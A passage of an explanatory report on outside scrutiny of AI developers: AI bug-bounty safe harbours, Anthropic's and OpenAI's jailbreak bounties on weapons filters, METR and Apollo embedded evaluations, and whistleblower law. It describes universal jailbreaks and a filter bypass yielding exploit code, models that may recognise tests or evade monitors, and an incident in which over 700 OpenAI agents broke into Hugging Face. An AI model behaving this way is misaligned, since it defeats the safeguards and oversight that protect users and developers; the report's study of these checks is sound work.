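HackerOne's guidance addresses several of the complaints from 2024. It protects researchers who test for unintended outputs or for ways to bypass safety measures. A company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. HackerOne lists the 2025 flaw-reporting proposal among the recommendations it followed.

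HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change which systems or flaws a programme covers. The AI version also applies only to systems that the company owns or controls, so the maker of a therapy app could not authorise tests of the OpenAI or Google model it runs on.

The scheme's text is good, but HackerOne named no adopters when it announced it. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbour field was empty in the May 2026 record of its main bounty, and the "sole discretion" wording in that bounty's policy conflicts with HackerOne's guidance. The field was also empty for an older Anthropic programme that did have the standard security protection. OpenAI has run its security bounty through a competitor, Bugcrowd, and Google runs its own, so neither would adopt the scheme simply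 by using HackerOne.

### Data access under European law

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as such.

For data that is not public, such as records of how a platform recommends posts, a researcher applies to a national regulator. Applicants must:

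- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure
- show that they need it for the research
- commit to publishing the results free of charge

The research has to be about systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, or about the measures a platform takes against those risks. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

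Data that anyone can see on the platform is easier to get. Researchers at nonprofits can qualify for access without belonging to a research organisation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The act only partly covers chatbots. An online platform, in the legal sense, stores its users' content and distributes it to the public, which a chatbot does not do in a private conversation. A chatbot that searches the web more plausibly counts as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. However, the duties apply only once the Commission designates a service, and designating the search function might not cover everything else people do with ChatGPT. Grok is a simpler case in one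 respect, because it posts public replies on X, which is already a designated platform.

Even where Article 40 applies, it gives access to data, not permission to test how a chatbot responds to forbidden requests.

### Anthropic's bounties on its weapons filters

In a bug bounty, a company does authorise such requests and pays for the successful ones. If the company publishes enough detail, the bounty can also be a controlled test of a safety claim, with a fixed target, a definition of failure and a record of how hard people tried.

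The best-documented example concerns filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2024 it offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded.

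Anthropic published the result on February 3, 2025, and described the prototype as robust to "thousands of hours" of human attacks. It admitted that the prototype had refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the 3,000 hours of attacks had tested a system that Anthropic considered impractical to deploy. It had since built a more practical version, but it supported that version with automated tests, in which the share of successful attacks fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them.

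The company then opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons, and added cash prizes two days later. Participants made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

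Anthropic added these results to the same page within days and named the winners. It concluded, fairly modestly, that the filters "can help mitigate these risks", especially in combination with other methods. It had already warned in the original text that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak, so the update qualified its claims without retreating from them. But the summary at the top of the page still describes only the prototype's success and the automated tests, and a reader who stops there won't learn that anyone broke the system.

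### How much a bounty without a winner proves

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the true rate is probably below about one per 1,000 hours, by the usual rough rule for tests without a failure. At a rate near that limit, 25 people working full time would still find about one a week, because together they work 1,000 hours.

The two results are also more consistent than they seem. If the prototype had been as breakable as the demo, with one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of work, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would still have been about 44%. This estimate is crude because it treats every hour as equally productive, whereas all four people who cleared the demo did so near the end, presumably after learning from earlier attempts. As Anthropic points out, the demo was also easier to break because it gave people quicker feedback than a real attacker would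 get and because the company deliberately left the filters unchanged throughout.

If the demo had lasted five days instead of seven, Anthropic could have truthfully announced a second test without a winner.

The definition of success did too. Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted in 2024, since a technique that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. The demo's results support this. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question and four passed the last. Anthropic also gives 339 as the total number of participants, so it may have counted only people who passed at least one question, and the first may have been the easiest. Even so, it would be fair to report the week's results either as 339 people getting an answer they shouldn't have or as one person finding a universal jailbreak.

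There is a decent argument for the stricter standard, since building a weapon takes many steps and an attacker who gets help with only one may not get far. That standard suits the claim that the filters prevent serious help with a weapon, but not the claim that Claude does not answer such questions.

Measurement can also go wrong. Outsiders know about the demo's grading errors only because Anthropic published them. An automated grader decided whether answers were detailed enough to count, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. It re-graded the entries of two people who had fallen one question short.

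### Newer programmes

Since then, the bounties on weapons safeguards have become more generous and, for the most part, more private.

| Programme | Who could enter | What counted as full success | Top prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Invited testers | One technique for all ten questions | $15,000 | No winner |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The public | One technique for all eight questions | $20,000 | One winner |
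| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited testers | One technique that works across many weapons topics | $25,000 | Not given in the announcement or its update |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Vetted applicants | One prompt for all ten questions | $25,000 | Entrants may not disclose findings |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Vetted applicants | One prompt for all five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Entrants may not disclose findings |

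In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) tested an updated version of its filters before releasing it, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI (2025) and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, kept it private and doubled the top prize. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether it did so because nobody had won, or because somebody had and it wanted to find more flaws.

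The public programmes have a different gap, which is that they exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that anyone can apply to. It pays for several other kinds of flaw, including text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. Google's AI reward programme, launched in October 2025, asks people to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback button instead.

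OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacking flaw only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but an attack that worked one time in three would still be a serious problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The harms that families complain about are even less suited to OpenAI's rules. The company decides case by case whether to pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, and only considers those with a specific fix. A report that ChatGPT becomes less safe in long conversations would be hard to submit under that rule, although Common Sense Media considered the problem important enough to warn parents about.

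### The case for bounties

Companies have a good reply to much of this. Serious attacks take skill and time, and a bounty attracts people who have both. Anthropic ran its 2024 and May 2025 programmes on safeguards it had not yet released, so it could repair faults before they affected anyone. Companies also have an obvious reason to keep a finding secret when it is a working method of getting an AI model to help with a biological weapon.

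The prizes look smaller when divided by the hours all the participants spent. If one person had won the $15,000 in 2024, it would have come to about $5 an hour. The demo paid about $15 an hour. Someone with a valuable jailbreak might get a better offer elsewhere, so OpenAI's increase to $50,000 makes sense.

A company could also limit the secrecy by keeping the technique confidential but publishing the number of entrants, the hours they spent, the definition of success and how many people achieved it, as Anthropic did after the demo. Without those figures, a company's statement that it ran a bounty shows little more than effort. An entrant who signs a non-disclosure agreement can no longer supply them. A critic who mainly wants to correct a public claim may do better to test the ordinary product and risk a ban.

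### The Amazon report on Fable 5

In 2026, a jailbreak report that had not come from a bounty led to one. Amazon researchers found a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one. Their report prompted the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

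Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was and maintained that the finding had not exposed any hacking ability unique to its strongest models. It still added a filter that, by its own figure, blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases" but also flags harmless coding requests more often. If the filter missed exactly 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, but that is a separate claim and needs its own test.

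Few critics could do what Amazon did, because Amazon is a large technology company that works with Anthropic on security and sells access to its models, and its report was backed by the power of the US government. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for everyone else to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it. The scale improves on counting only universal jailbreaks because it also scores partial successes, and critics can dispute each component separately.

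The baseline changes over time, however. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw discovered in 2021. This would have been serious at the time, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. That is reasonable as a measure of added danger, but it also means that a jailbreak's score can fall because other companies have released models that can do the same thing, even if the developer's safeguards are as weak as before.

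## Reviewers invited inside the company

Bounty hunters and independent testers can examine only what a company makes available to them. Some developers also invite reviewers inside to examine unreleased models, incident records and monitoring data, and to question staff. METR has piloted such risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

### What inside access adds

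In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mainly through an API, the connection software companies use to build on a model. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

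From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and how staff used AI. This access let them estimate how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI, which they could not have done by testing a single model.

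They could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, a figure 1.5% below two. Readers of the public version could not have known the gap might be that small. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

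Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model may have been running inside the company for months. Testing the model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo was hoping to do embedded evaluations itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face incident supports Apollo's argument, since the trouble started in an internal test.

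Monitoring is especially hard to check from outside. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The terms that decide independence

Access does the public little good if the reviewers cannot report what they found. Before relying on an invited review, it is worth asking:

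- who paid for it, and what else the reviewers receive from the company
- who chose the question and the material
- who can remove passages, on what grounds, and whether the reviewers may say so
- who can block publication
- who can end the arrangement

Payment is the easiest of a reviewer's ties to a company to check, but it may not be the most important. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free tokens, the units companies use to charge for model use. It could probably have managed without the free tokens, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but only Anthropic could give it access to the company's internal data.

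The question reviewers are asked makes a bigger difference. Criticising a company's argument is a different job from independently working out how dangerous its models are. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) critiqued an argument that Anthropic had built from evidence it selected, though METR saw the unredacted report and could question staff. A reviewer in that position may find the flaws in the argument and still miss a danger that the company never thought to discuss.

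Almost every company will insist on a right to redact, and it should do so for descriptions of unrepaired security flaws. The right is harder to abuse if reviewers can disclose that the company used it and whether their conclusions depended on the redacted material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could redact information or withdraw, but METR sent them the draft to notify them, not to get their approval. METR was then able to tell readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

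### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In its August report, Anthropic said that the risk of misalignment in its models leading to a catastrophe was "low" as of July 2026. The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Few outsiders have the time or knowledge to assess it, and those who try have to work from a redacted version.

Jurkovic and colleagues had the full internal version, but they used no other material and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators.

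METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is not very reassuring, because each new model is less limited, whereas a good safeguard might keep working for a while. METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, a month before the review came out. Anyone who quotes METR as agreeing that the risk was "low" should add that this referred to July's models.

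The reviewers agreed with the rating but were much harsher about the argument for it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic would have written much the same report whether the risk was low or moderate, nobody can tell from the report which it is, and the reviewers had to base their agreement on what they knew about the models' abilities.

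Anthropic's third main claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment which it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It bases this partly on its assessment of how the models behave in tests. But it also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that knows it is being tested could behave better than it otherwise would.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's fifth claim, that it would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, depends partly on that monitoring. Readers of the review learn the reviewers' conclusion but not the examples behind it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because a list of what its monitors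 miss would help anyone trying to evade them, but it could still have publicly described the monitoring less favourably.

Anthropic commented on a draft of the review, and METR made minor changes that did not alter any conclusion. There is no sign so far that Anthropic revised the August report in response.

Anthropic prepared changes to two reports while METR was reviewing them. One was about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR (2026) assessed the February 11 version of that report, then a new version it received on March 3. The other was the February risk report. Even after the changes, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

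METR accepted Anthropic's overall view of the risk in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026, despite serious objections to the reasoning in at least two of those cases. Anthropic may have been right each time. A case in which METR decided that one of the company's ratings was wrong would be a much better test of the arrangement, but nobody has seen one yet.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

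In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside reviewers "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. People in the field call such reviewers embedded evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with this access. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

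EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six-member team's equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the team can publish its conclusions without a company veto. These terms are a real improvement on those of the misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

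Anthropic also writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part, but seems unlikely to fully meet the operational part because its team uses Anthropic's computers, desks and tokens.

Anthropic kept its right to redact. In the announcement, it gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. For METR's first assessment with this deeper access, published on November 5, the right extended to any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used the right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

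Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason if one thinks AI is already advancing too fast. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the content.

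Readers see METR's conclusion but only a fraction of the support for it. METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark analysis it was able to publish gives 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of calculation. Readers can't see what persuaded METR to settle near two. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might have settled on a different number.

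Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before the terms were public, and answered with a flat "No". METR is small. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

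METR's published criticism makes it hard to dismiss the group as captive. But Gyges is right that revocable access is a problem. Amodei compared the plan to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften their criticism, and outsiders won't know what the reviewer toned down.

### OpenAI's reviewers after the Hugging Face incident

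OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved and reasoned during the July incident, and it could redact their report. The reviewers counted more than 700 agents, which corrected the impression that there had been a single attacker. But studying the agents cannot establish whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test on June 27, when a monitoring tool issued an alert. That question matters at least as much to the company's claims about its monitoring as the agents' behavior does.

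In a second exercise, one employee from each group spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in October. These suggest that OpenAI's newer monitoring could miss some attacks, though they don't disprove the company's claim that it would have caught the July break-in.

OpenAI then moved towards longer engagements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these voluntary agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. Assessors who notice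 something odd in the selected material have to ask for more, whereas an employee could often look into it directly.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Subject | Risk assessments, beginning with the speed of AI research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it |
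| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, in the first assessment | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the reviewers can say about redactions | That the company made them, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

On paper, Apollo is slightly better protected against redaction than METR, but it faces an additional restriction on interviews. It cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had dismissed an alert, and Apollo had neither an attestation nor a matching record, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. But when OpenAI does attest, critics gain a precise statement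 from the company that they can later use against it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims. Apollo will assess four, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. The results are easier for outsiders to use than an overall rating because they show which claim failed.

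In the first phase of its agreement with OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about their safety.

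### Audits a company cannot refuse

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

A developer that dislikes an invited reviewer's findings can invite no one the next year, but the Illinois law will still require another audit. The agreements OpenAI signed two months after Altman's pledge also show how much a voluntary offer can shrink, and nobody outside the company could insist on the original version.

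Invited reviewers can work faster than auditors and in more technical depth. METR and Redwood found faults in OpenAI's monitoring within three months of the Hugging Face incident, while the first Illinois audits are still more than a year away. METR's October review covered models that had already been superseded, so a yearly audit could also go out of date quickly. Invited reviewers can run new experiments when they find something strange, whereas an auditor typically checks a company against a fixed standard. If that standard is the developer's own safety framework, the companies with the vaguest promises will pass most easily.

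Making audits compulsory does not guarantee a good auditor, either. Companies normally choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and few organisations understand frontier models well enough to audit them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Invited reviews are also hard to repeat, since nobody without the same access can redo METR's analysis.

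### What affected people can get from these reviews

People harmed by an AI system cannot choose the reviewer, add a question or see the evidence. The questions so far have been almost entirely about catastrophes, so a parent could not learn from these reviews whether ChatGPT is safe for a teenager. METR's reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research but not the section on chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic had just admitted to an eleven-month gap in its filters for that subject.

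The benefit to affected people is mostly indirect. Before October 2026, someone who suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked could only speculate. They can now cite three reviewers who read the withheld examples and came to that conclusion. METR's table of evidence it could not discuss may also help officials with subpoena powers decide what to ask for.

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, may become an exception. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about working together on evaluation. An organisation harmed by an AI developer could therefore end up reviewing one from the inside, but it would be reviewing OpenAI's competitor rather than OpenAI.

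Reviewers could give affected people some influence, without showing them confidential files, by inviting questions from the public before starting work. They could then answer the questions in the published review or explain why they couldn't. Apollo has already promised to list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI, though Apollo and OpenAI chose the questions.

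## Disclosures by employees and former employees

Employees can see how a company works without relying on an invitation that the company can withdraw. Some also know what the company knew when it made a safety claim, which outsiders usually have to guess. SB 53's good-faith exemption is much harder to claim for a false statement if an engineer had already told management that the statement was wrong.

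After leaving OpenAI, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) used their inside knowledge to dispute the company's public statements in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which they addressed to California's governor and legislative leaders in support of an earlier safety bill. OpenAI had described its deployment practices as "cautious" and "gradual", but they wrote that GPT-4 had been deployed early in India, in violation of the company's own safety procedures. Microsoft had run this early deployment as a test in its Bing search engine. When the *New York Times* reported Kokotajlo's account in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then investigated and confirmed that it had.

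### Inside the company, to an official, or in public

An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office or the board. It is the quickest way to get a false claim corrected, because the company can edit the page containing the claim, and it rarely raises confidentiality problems. It also leaves a record that the company knew about the false claim. But if the people who receive the report do nothing, nobody outside the company learns about the problem.

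An employee can report a concern confidentially to an authority that can demand documents, such as a state attorney general. The law protects these reports more than other disclosures, provided that the employee and the concern fit the categories in the statute, but the public may learn nothing for years.

Employees and former employees can get evidence directly to affected people by disclosing it publicly, through a journalist or on social media. American law protects public disclosure much less, and an employee who hands over confidential documents risks being fired and sued. Someone who resigns and gives only an opinion risks less, unless they have signed away the right to criticise the company.

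### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign away, for life, their right to criticize the company. The news site Vox revealed the agreement on May 17, in a report quoted by Willison (2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, and people who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused with nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

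The next day OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he also wrote that he "did not know this was happening". On May 22 Vox published leaked documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company power over former employees' equity and, as Business Insider reported, bore Altman's signature. The signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), a former OpenAI researcher later accused him of lying to staff about the agreements.

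On May 23, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). Few challenges to an AI company have worked so quickly. It probably helped that the evidence was in the company's own documents and that current staff could see they would face the same terms.

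On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles. Stars and Stripes (2024) summarised them:

- no agreements that prohibit criticism over risks
- an anonymous process for raising concerns
- a culture that supports criticism
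- no retaliation against people who share confidential information publicly after other processes have failed

The signatories wanted protections beyond ordinary whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, less than two weeks after the company dropped its threat.

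The same month, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which bans agreements that stop people from reporting to it. Their July 1 letter to its chair asked for swift and aggressive enforcement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, calls the agreements illegal, which was one side's view. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation, according to the newspaper's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.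 Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, then asked OpenAI for the revised agreements and how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities.

There is no publicly known finding against OpenAI on the complaint. The press reports had already changed the agreements before anyone filed it.

### What SB 53 protects

California now bars part of what OpenAI did, under whistleblower rules that *CA SB53* added to the state's Labor Code.

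- **Who:** "Covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Summaries can hide how narrow this is. O’Melveny, for example, refers simply to employees. The definition does not mention contractors.
- **What:** Information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers.
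- **To whom:** The Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.
- **Anonymous channel:** Large developers must provide an internal one, with monthly updates to the person who reported. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses.
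- **Remedies:** An employee can sue, ask for a temporary court order and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

The company may not use a contract to prevent these reports. This ban covers an agreement that stops a safety researcher from going to the Attorney General, but not necessarily a promise never to criticise the company in the press. Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but criticised the law's protections overall.

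Other staff have to rely mainly on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects California workers who report violations of any law to the government or within their company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes it as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies, but notes that it does not cover reports of serious risks when no law has been broken.

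### European law and the AI Office's tool

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2, 2026. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former workers and job applicants. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. If they then suffer retaliation, the employer has to justify its treatment of them.

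The directive also protects some public disclosures. A worker can go to the press after reporting to an authority and getting no appropriate response within the deadline, usually three months. They can go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or would probably be futile.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Insiders can use it to report anonymously and directly to the office, which enforces the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. But the EU's Whistleblower Directive takes effect through national laws, and an engineer employed in San Francisco may not be able to rely on a European court to protect their job.

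### The bill in Congress

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill led by Grassley, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report certain problems to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. It would cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

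A worker who won a case would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and compensation. They would have to complain to the Department of Labor first, but could go to court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force the dispute into private arbitration.

Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and US Senate records show that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues still described these as proposals.

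They prefer the federal standard and write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic. But SB 53 also protects reports of violations, and that protection is more useful in a dispute about a published claim.

### An engineer who thinks the system card is wrong

Suppose a system card states that the company monitors all internal use of its AI agents in real time. An engineer knows that one large system is not connected to the monitoring. No agent has misbehaved there, and the engineer does not think a catastrophe is close.

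The engineer can't rely on SB 53's protection for reporting a specific and substantial danger. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements probably covers a claim about monitoring meant to stop agents from evading control. The engineer could therefore report the card as a suspected violation, which requires reasonable cause to believe the card violates SB 53, not proof.

| Who reports | To whom | Likely protection |
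|---|---|---|
| An engineer responsible for managing these risks | The Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | SB 53 |
| An engineer on an unrelated product in California | A government agency, their manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Section 1102.5 |
| A contractor | Anyone | Uncertain, since SB 53 protects employees. The federal bill would cover contractors but might not cover this concern |
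| An employee in the EU | The AI Office or a national authority | The EU directive, if the statement may breach the AI Act |
| Any employee in California | A journalist | None under SB 53 |

If the false statement were about protecting teenagers from advice on self-harm, SB 53 would be little help, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover such advice. The engineer would have to identify another law the statement might break, such as a consumer-protection law, and rely on section 1102.5.

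The federal bill would not automatically cover the engineer either, because it refers to violations of federal law and SB 53 is a state law. Unless there was a substantial danger or a security lapse, the engineer would need to argue that the card broke a federal rule, perhaps the ban on deceptive business practices.

Starting with a dated internal report that quotes the card and names the unmonitored system usually makes sense. The company may have made an honest mistake and may correct it within a day. If it instead repeats the claim in its next card, it will have difficulty arguing that it acted in good faith. An engineer who expects retaliation or thinks managers might destroy evidence has good reason to go to the Attorney General first.

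### Meta's chatbot rules

Internal documents can be more persuasive than witnesses. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

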